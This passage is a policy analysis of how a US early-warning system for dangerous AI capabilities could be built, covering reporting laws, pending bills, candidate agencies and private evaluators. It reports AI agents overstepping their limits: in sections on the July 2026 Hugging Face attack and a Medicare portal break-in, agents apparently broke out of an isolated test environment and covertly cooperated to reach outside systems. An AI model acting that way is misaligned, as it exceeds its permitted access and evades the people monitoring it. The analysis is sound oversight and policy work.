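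Hersman would start with biology, where companies and government have no established channel for discussing intelligence about attempts to make weapons. Such attempts are rare, and the intelligence about them is highly secret. Cyberattacks are common, and organisations already have ways to share unclassified information about them.

The main practical obstacle is security clearances. These take a long time to obtain and are limited to US citizens, but AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman therefore wants a small core of cleared experts, one-off briefings for others, and "tear line" reports, which leave out the secret parts so that more people can read them. Suppose the centre learned that a hostile state was mapping water utilities. It could use a tear-line report to tell the pump firm to finish its repair by a certain date without revealing how the government knew. CSET, the think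 tank that hosted the workshop on automated AI research, also supports two-way sharing, but notes that some intelligence cannot be passed on because it would reveal too much about its sources.

| | Coordinated disclosure | AI Threat Fusion Center |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Restricts who sees a report, but can share it with defenders who have no clearance | Protects classified intelligence, but few people can see the full picture |
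| Speed | Can alert a whole group at once; too many reports would slow it down | Quick between cleared members; needs secure premises and clearances first, and an extra step to inform anyone else |
| Trust | Legal protection for those who report, and penalties for companies that don't | Companies help to govern it and receive intelligence in return |

Coordinated disclosure is the better design for the pump finding, because the people who have to act are software engineers and utility staff. A fusion centre could delay them if officials classified the finding as well as the intelligence around it. The case for the centre's classified channel is stronger for a biological finding, because a description of the capability might help an attacker and the first defenders would mostly be government scientists. The two designs could be combined by having a coordinator receive every report and pass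 the most sensitive ones to the centre.

The government has also planned something less ambitious. Cybersecurity Dive reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre, where AI companies would probably share information about threats and brief officials. Such centres already exist for individual industries. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a body covering every kind of AI risk would receive far too many reports to spot the few that matter. Hersman wants close coordination with these centres, but sees them as handling incidents and software weaknesses, not classified threats.

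### Protecting those who report

Companies told O'Brien and colleagues in 2024 that they feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, later told American lawmakers that companies needed "good and quick and sensitive channels" for novel threats, according to Axios.

American law already provides some of the protection. The government can refuse freedom-of-information requests for trade secrets and has standard rules for handling sensitive information that is not classified. O'Brien and colleagues would add written agreements in which agencies promise to use a report only for stated purposes. These agreements could support a voluntary scheme if Congress never made reporting compulsory.

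Liability is harder to deal with. Hersman points out that export-control law restricts sharing information that could help spread weapons. A laboratory that passes a controlled finding to the wrong person could face civil penalties or prosecution, so it may be safer to say nothing. Competition law is another worry, because leading companies that pool information can look like a cartel. In 2014, the US competition authorities said that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally cause a problem. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this may not apply to AI capabilities, because a new capability is a commercial secret, unlike a hacker's methods. Hersman suggests that the centre combine anonymised data itself, so that companies don't send their data to one another.

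Both proposals include legal protection for companies that report. Hersman also wants a firewall to stop regulators and the police from using shared threat data to punish those companies. How far this protection should go is debatable, but a law could protect the act of reporting without giving immunity for what the company does next. A company should not be fined for discovering that its model can find eighteen flaws. But if it then released the model carelessly and attackers broke into a utility, the earlier report should not excuse it.

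If a company still stays silent, a warning depends on individuals. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, employees and contractors of American AI companies had no whistleblower protection specific to this work, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Existing government hotlines also lacked staff who understood AI. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a dedicated unit whose staff would know which reports to escalate. In their biology example, the academic testers would report to this unit if the tool's developer ignored them and had no duty to report.

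California has since filled part of the gap with SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI. It bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An outside evaluator or an engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on more general laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to strengthen protection for people who report security weaknesses in AI, broken laws or dangers to the public. It was still before Congress when IFP reviewed it in 2026.

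### What must developers report today?

Both designs are proposals. Developers' existing duties come mainly from California and the European Union, and New York will add its own on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: incidents | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police |
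| California's SB 53: internal use | A large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
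| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. European law is vague about timing, but a voluntary code of practice that most leading developers have signed sets deadlines for a first report. A developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

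These rules mostly cover incidents, and the pump finding is only a test result. In California, the finding might appear in a quarterly summary if the company was already using the model internally and judged the risk catastrophic. That summary could arrive almost three months after the test.

European rules come closer to early warning. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that follow the code also send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards, usually by the time they put it on the market. The AI Office would know early that a large model was coming, but might not learn about the eighteen flaws until its release.

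### Would these laws have caught the July incident?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of disclosure laws, because it did real damage and involved unreleased models. IFP claims that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose it. The RAISE Act could not have done so because it was not yet in force, but that leaves open whether the incident would meet the definitions in either law.

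SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, caused either by tampering with or theft of a model or by loss of control over one. Nobody was hurt in the July attack, so neither applies. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the attack suggests harm on that scale.

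The fourth leaves some room for argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills rather than deception, so that exception may not apply. A regulator could argue that the agents deceived the people monitoring them by cooperating covertly and leaving an isolated environment. OpenAI could answer that breaking out is not deception, and that an attack on one company did not make fifty deaths more likely. IFP's reading is probably right, but a court could decide otherwise.

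Even if the laws had applied, their deadlines might have made little difference. The next table shows when a report would have been due in two of the 2026 cases, assuming that each rule covered the incident and that the deadline was counted from when OpenAI discovered or recorded it.

| Incident | 72 hours (New York) | Five days (EU code) | 15 days (California) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
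| Hugging Face attack, discovered on 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August | Disclosed its agents' role in late July |
| Medicare portal break-in, recorded by 12 August | 15 August | 17 August | 27 August | Told the Australian government on 10 September |

California's deadline would not have brought the news about Hugging Face any sooner, because OpenAI disclosed it before the deadline would have passed. In the Medicare case, California's rule would have produced a report at least 14 days before the company's email, and New York's at least 26 days before. But that report would have gone to an American state office, and SB 53 does not require California to tell a foreign victim. A company can therefore meet a reporting law's deadline while the people who need to act remain uninformed.

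The definitions matter more here than the deadlines. They rely on deaths, injuries and very large losses, which suits a law meant to spare companies from reporting every malfunction. An early warning system also needs reports of break-ins that hurt nobody, because the next model may do worse. A broader trigger could cover any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if it causes no damage. This would bring in more reports of minor incidents, but companies would not have to decide whether an escape showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

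### Thirty days' access, if the company agrees

The federal government has so far relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies then had to design a framework through which developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the framework's deadline as 1 August.

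The access comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order as promising to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order also says it does not authorise compulsory licences or approval for new models.

Unlike a written report, direct access lets government testers look for abilities that the company missed. But it comes late, and 30 days' notice before wider sharing could leave water utilities three months short if they need four months to install a repair. The order's test is also limited to cyberattacks, so it would not identify a model that was dangerous only in biology.

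It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement will be in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to take down its newest models. A developer deciding whether to offer access now has to consider what officials might do if it refuses, and what they might do with a bad result. Hersman thinks the government's use of its powers that month, which looked punitive and arbitrary, has left trust low on both sides.

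### The bills before Congress

IFP reviewed two federal bills that would make some of this voluntary cooperation mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, resembles SB 53 but would apply nationally. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. They would also have to periodically send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and publish how they consider risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally.

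The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, has a trigger much closer to an early warning. It would require a report on an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Despite the bill's name, the report would be required even if no incident had occurred. The trigger is also narrow, because the words "without prompting" could exclude a model that does the same research whenever an employee asks.

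The American AI Security Act goes further than either. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and release plans, before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, with a possible 30-day extension.

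The developer would then generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, which makes this closer to a licence than a warning. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. In the pump case, the bill would stop the company from reporting on Monday and releasing on Friday. But even 60 days would cover only half the time the utilities need, unless the NSA recommended a longer wait. The review would also come too late for incidents during training or internal use, including the one in July.

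On 17 November, Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace a government review. His bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, which have little time to consider it. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

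The next Congress may be more receptive. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the November elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a bill that every Democrat supported would also need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win those four votes, since concern about AI is strong among voters of both parties and several Republican senators already favour action.

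The president's veto is a much bigger obstacle, because Trump opposes binding rules. Overriding it takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On those seat counts, a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection might get that much support, though he is more confident about measures against model theft. He doubts that much stricter rules would get enough votes. If he is right, reporting duties like the FRONTIER Act's have better prospects than a compulsory NSA review, unless Congress attaches the review to a bill the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill.

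A new federal law could also weaken reporting. In June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, members of both parties released a draft that would create national rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. If the final version overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without imposing an equivalent reporting duty, developers would have to send American authorities fewer reports than they do now.

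Congress can get some information without passing a law. Its committees can hold hearings and require company staff to answer under oath, and the president can't veto either step. Wiblin suggests asking which models the leading companies are training now and whether they have run safety tests whose results were too embarrassing to publish.

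## Who should run the system?

The bills before Congress would send developers' reports to different places. The FRONTIER Act names the Commerce Department, while the American AI Security Act would give the NSA access to the model itself. Whoever receives a report also decides how seriously to take it, so the choice of host affects everything that follows. A suitable host needs:

- the technical skill to bring out a model's full ability and to recognise a misleading result
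- access to models before their release, preferably while they are still in training
- staff with security clearances, who can compare a finding with secret intelligence
- independence from the companies it tests, and from politicians who would prefer a different answer
- the trust of companies, which will otherwise tell it as little as they can
- the trust of the public, who cannot check secret findings for themselves

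Some of these requirements conflict. Companies are most open with a body that cannot punish them, but the public may think such a body is too friendly with industry. Security clearances let staff use classified intelligence, but they keep results out of public view.

The table rates seven candidates. The ratings are an editorial judgement, and the reasons for them follow.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Access to unreleased models | Security clearance | Independence | Companies' trust | Public trust |
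|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as it stood in late 2026 | Good, but no permanent director | Good, but voluntary | Partial | Weak | Good | Weak |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Good on chips, weak on models | Weak | Good | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| National Security Agency | Good on cyberattacks only | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| White House office | Weak | Partial | Good | Weak | Partial | Weak |
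| Enlarged CAISI, set up by law | Good, if it can hire | Good | Good, once it has secure computers | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Private evaluators | Good | Partial; the company decides | Weak | Weak while companies pay | Good | Partial |
| International body | Partial | Weak | Weak | Good | Weak | Partial |

The enlarged CAISI does best, but it exists only on paper, and a plan tends to look better than a working institution.

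### What CAISI has done

CAISI already does much of the testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give it early access. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

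CAISI has unusually deep access for a voluntary scheme. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, so CAISI can draw on some national security expertise without hiring the specialists itself.

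All of this depends on the goodwill of companies and the Commerce Secretary, because no law establishes the centre. It has had three names since 2023. When it dropped the name AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, though Tom's Hardware found that the centre's core work stayed much the same. The autumn 2026 change to CAISSI replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term.

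The centre also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job in April. He held it for only four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as acting director.

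Burns's removal shows how hard it is to meet the requirements for both skill and independence. Most people who can test a leading model learned how at one of a few companies. If selling their shares does not make them independent enough, the centre has to recruit from a very small group.

By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had still not resumed publishing them (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests at least one large developer trusts it. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

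CAISI also faces a technical gap, which others share. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. In the incidents of 2026, agents with ordinary tasks made this kind of mistake by taking steps that nobody had intended.

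### Less independence, or more influence?

On 12 October, CNA relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would mean the White House became involved in about April, the same month Burns joined and left.

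The Associated Press added in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who did not want to be named, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the centre. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree on the direction of the change.

Critics fear a loss of independence because officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If the centre found that a leading American model was dangerous, staff who report to the White House would have to deliver that unwelcome finding to an administration that has praised the industry's growth.

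Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions on AI. The concern is reasonable, because a warning that reaches only a middle-ranking official in Commerce could go unused, like the intelligence Easterly described from before the 2001 attacks.

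A testing centre can have access to decision-makers without giving them control over its findings. It could send its results straight to the president while the president's staff had no say in what it tested, concluded or published. The reported arrangement puts White House officials in charge of the centre's staff. Because the centre currently publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is influencing the results.

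The pessimistic reading has somewhat better support so far, because publication has already ended and the extra influence and money are still only hoped for. But there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, and publication may have stopped for another reason, such as the loss of directors or a growing share of classified work. Good signs would include a permanent director, a return to publishing, and a published result that embarrassed a company on good terms with the White House.

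### A White House office

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

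The force's connections would make it a good recipient of warnings. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, his duties include planning responses to threats that AI makes possible. The force could tell several agencies to act on the same day, which CAISI could not do.

A White House office would be a poor judge of whether a warning was justified. Its main task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and an alert about an American model might mean slowing that model down. Such an office also tends to lose expertise when its staff leave. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the technology investors who first led Trump's AI policy, both stepped down earlier in 2026.

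The White House has already started giving its own assessments of AI capabilities. After officials met six AI companies on 3 December, it repeated a government assessment that the companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names no agency behind the assessment. The assessment may well be right, but a finding of no threat needs evidence just as a warning does, and cryptographers cannot check it without seeing the work behind it.

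Public trust is also a difficulty, because Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael frames AI safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

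### The National Security Agency

The NSA already has a strong claim to host the system for cyberattacks. Under the executive order of June 2026, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models". According to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, the director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and representatives of the Department of War (the Defense Department). According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, the agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, among others, when they design the test. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

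The agency knows how real attackers work, and nearly everyone it employs has a clearance. It would have less to offer on biology.

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it can have a reason to keep a flaw secret. It reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for years before somebody leaked it in 2017. Within weeks, attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If a model found hundreds of flaws, the agency would have to decide whether to disclose each one, and the firms that could fix them would not know about these decisions.

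AI companies have reasons both to trust and to distrust the NSA. It belongs to the Department of War, which announced agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026 to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The agreements give the companies experience of secret work, but they also make the department a customer of the firms whose models it would assess. In March, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the declaration "Orwellian".

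Secrecy has made matters worse. When the administration briefed companies on its unpublished testing framework in August, even those that were supposed to volunteer had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor noted that if the framework stayed secret, companies outside the meeting would have to decide whether to join without reading it.

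### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. In September 2024 it proposed that developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters report quarterly on planned training runs and safety test results. The bureau never completed the proposal, which depended on an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

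The bureau's knowledge of who buys chips would help with monitoring computing power, the earliest warning signal. IFP, for its own reasons, wants the bureau to track sales of American chips. But the bureau's job is to license exports and punish violations. A company that sent it a worrying test result would be reporting to the agency that can block its exports, and the bureau would still need someone else to interpret the result. It would do better to supply chip data to a testing centre than to run one.

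### An enlarged CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI within the Commerce Department, rather than creating a new institution. The expanded center, "CAISI+", would have separate divisions for evaluation, emergency response and research, and 80 to 150 technical staff. The memo's figures date from mid-2025.

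The memo's main addition is guaranteed access to senior decision-makers. The law would make the director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put assessments in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. The centre could also issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through channels like those used for terrorism warnings. These powers would provide much of the influence that supporters of the White House move hope for, without having White House staff manage the centre.

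The centre would also have its own secure computers, because some tests need direct access to a model's parameters and others use secret information, such as nuclear weapons designs. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one large model in 2024. Protecting them would be the hard part, because the core facility would need to have no connection to outside networks and be able to withstand attack by a hostile state, a standard that the memo says neither existing data centres nor AI companies meet. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

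The memo concedes that the centre would need such a facility to hold models' parameters without an unacceptable risk of theft. Testing on developers' premises would avoid creating another copy, but their security may be no better, and officials may be unwilling to take nuclear secrets there.

The plan needed at least 18 months to reach full strength, and its target was early 2027. CAISI had no permanent director going into the last weeks of 2026, so any new version would have to start later and from a weaker position.

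The memo suggests that the centre might need powers to demand evidence, similar to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. That board is also a separate agency. Congress took it out of the Transportation Department in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. CAISI+ would not have the same independence, because it would remain under the Commerce Secretary, whose department promotes American industry.

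A fully separate agency would be more independent, but it would lose the practical help available within Commerce. IFP points out that CAISI is in the same department as the government's measurement laboratories, its leading semiconductor experts and the officials who control chip exports. As a compromise, Congress could keep CAISI in Commerce and pass a law that gives its director a fixed term, protects its right to publish and requires it to tell Congress whenever an official overrules a finding. A determined president could still apply pressure, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

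### Dividing the work

No single agency has all the necessary knowledge, so IFP would make CAISI the hub and give each specialist agency responsibility for the dangers it understands best.

| Body | Its role in IFP's plan |
|---|---|
| White House | Sets overall policy on advanced AI, using CAISI's analysis |
| Commerce Department, through CAISI | Leads on AI technology; tests models and advises the other agencies |
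| NSA | Helps companies with security, tracks AI-driven attacks across them, and tells CAISI how well AI performs in its own code-breaking work |
| CISA | Manages cybersecurity risks with the NSA |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Manages biological risks |
| Treasury | Assesses and reduces risks to the financial system |
| NSA, CIA and FBI together | Watch foreign AI development and protect American companies from spies |

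A hub would see results from every field. If one model improved sharply in both hacking and virology, CAISI would notice, whereas the NSA and the health agency might each see only half of the change. The hub would also test each model once, and developers would prefer that to handling separate requests from five agencies.

IFP wants future executive orders to confirm that Commerce leads, but the June order gave the NSA's director the decisive judgement on cyber capabilities. The two arrangements could coexist if the NSA kept the classified cyber tests and shared the results with CAISI, which would also receive everything else.

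IFP's plan would weaken CAISI's independence by letting it sign contracts with the leading developers to support their safety and security work, for example by subsidising computing power for research. CAISI would then have a stake in the success of the safety teams it paid for. Another agency could hand out the money just as well.

### Could companies' own evaluators do the job?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. Embedded evaluators would have better access than CAISI has. In the pump case, one could learn about the eighteen flaws on the day of the test, before any office in Washington had opened a report.

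If a private evaluator's contract forbids disclosure, its findings stay within the company. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access and stop hiring them, so an evaluator that raises too many alarms may risk losing its next contract. Private evaluators can still publish uncomfortable findings, as METR did with its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But METR could do so because the company cooperated after the attack had become public.

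The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, depends on similar arrangements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would strengthen its internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and set up a board committee to read the results. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as self-regulation.

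At the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. These controls are supposed to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, so a good audit might have caught the weaknesses behind the July attack.

But an audit of controls checks whether a company's safeguards work, rather than warning about what its model can do. A company could pass while its model became far better at finding flaws in water pumps. The results go to the company's board, and under the accord as reported, nobody has to tell CAISI, the pump firm or the utilities.

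Financial auditing is a precedent for a mixed system. Companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts for years while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Private auditors still do the work, but they know the board may check it.

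Embedded evaluators could fit into an early warning system on similar terms. Their contracts would have to let them report a dangerous finding to the government without the company's permission. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring their own evaluators, and a company that dismissed an evaluator would have to tell the government why. IFP suggests that CAISI organise a group of outside evaluators, which would serve much the same purpose.

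Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing becomes unclear if companies are also building internal evaluation systems and hiring outsiders. But even well-protected outside evaluators could not replace a public body. Few have the security clearances needed to learn what hostile groups are planning, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from comparing companies.

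### Britain and the European Union

British and European arrangements differ most clearly in their legal power. UK AISI tests models but does not regulate anyone, so developers have little to fear from showing it a model early. It publishes a good deal, even about incidents in its own tests. It is ahead of its American counterpart in skill and public trust.

But its access is fragile, as it found when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States. A tester without legal powers cannot demand access to a model, and it is especially vulnerable to losing access if its country has few leading developers.

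The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority over developers of general-purpose models. Their duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

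The Act also lets a panel of scientists who are independent of AI developers send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel does not need a minister's permission, and the Commission can use its powers to investigate after an alert. But the scientists may have little information about a model until it is on sale, unless the Commission requests it from the company on their behalf.

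These powers are strongest over products on the European market. A developer can delay its European release, and the Commission's authority over a model that a company uses only in its American offices is less clear. The powers are also only months old, so there is little evidence of how developers respond to them.

For the United States, combining the two arrangements looks better than using either alone. CAISI could stay separate from regulation, as UK AISI is, so that engineers can talk openly to its testers, but also have a legal right to see unreleased models. A different agency would impose any penalties. Developers might still withhold information if they expected CAISI's findings to reach that agency, so the legal protections for reports matter as much as the choice of host.

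### Other countries and international bodies

Most governments would struggle to run a full system themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing, checking compliance and holding people to account. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

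A country in that position may have an office that could receive a warning, but no laboratory to confirm it and no routine for passing it on. It would depend on other governments for the technical work. The assessment also found clear gaps in sharing risk information across borders and in joint exercises, so help might not arrive quickly.

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the assessment. Zeng Yi works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, which suggests that Chinese developers and researchers are willing to discuss common tests and incident reports. The assessment is weaker evidence about China's own readiness, because some contributors have an interest in the result and public documents do not show how well an office works. It is explicitly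 not a ranking of countries.

An international body could be more independent of any one government than the other candidates, but it would have the worst access to models and information. If the United States hesitates to let British testers see a new model, it is unlikely to show one to an organisation that includes China. Most of the body's staff could not receive American intelligence, and companies would worry about which governments might read their reports.

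A network of national institutes is more realistic. Each would test the models it could reach, and they would share methods and general findings instead of models or secrets. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for evaluations that different countries can compare, and IFP wants national AI institutes to work together on guidelines and on technology for verifying agreements. Shared methods would be useful immediately because, if British and American testers measured models' hacking ability in the same way, each could interpret the other's alerts even if neither could show its evidence.

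The United States and China have started with something narrower. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken them for an American military operation. In such a case, a prompt message through the channel saying that the agents had escaped from a company's test could prevent retaliation, provided that Beijing believed it.

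A channel between governments can't work faster than the domestic reporting behind it, because the message would have to come from someone who knew what had happened. The channel is also meant for incidents, and neither country has much reason to tell a rival that its newest unreleased model can find flaws in water pumps. IFP would use the wider dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and prepare ways to check that both sides follow them.

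## Would a warning lead to action in time?

CSET (2024), a Georgetown University think tank, argued to Congress for compulsory reports on advanced models, but added that early warning "helps little if there can be no response to it". It suggested that Congress require developers to give a model with sophisticated hacking skills first to the people who defend critical infrastructure. It also suggested giving the government a power, perhaps a temporary one, to halt a dangerous model's development or release. Congress has enacted neither proposal, but in 2026 Anthropic chose to give defenders its model first, and the government improvised a halt with export controls.

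### How long does a response take?

A government or developer that receives a warning can respond in several ways. The times below come from real cases where possible, but other cases could be much faster or slower.

| Response | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Brief defenders | Hours or days, if the finding reaches the right office; the Medicare news took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office |
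| Give defenders the model first | Access can start at once; Anthropic's partners had roughly two months with a Mythos model before the public got a related one |
| Delay, restrict or withdraw a release | The same day, in June 2026 |
| Strengthen a model's safeguards | Under three weeks for one narrow weakness in June 2026 |
| Tighten security against theft | Limits on staff access can start at once; new secure facilities take far longer |
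| Replace weak encryption | Years; the American and British target is the start of 2031 |
| Prepare medical countermeasures | About eleven months for the first Covid-19 vaccines, from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation |

The quick measures pass on information or restrict the model, while the slow ones change something outside it. Restricting a model gives the slow measures more time, but only until somebody else has an equivalent. If open models trail the leaders by six to eight months, as CyberScoop reported, withholding a model could give the utilities the four months they need to repair their pumps, but not the eleven months needed to develop a vaccine. A response that slow would be ready in time only if the warning came long before any developer had the dangerous ability, or if preparations had already begun for some other reason.

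### The Mythos episode

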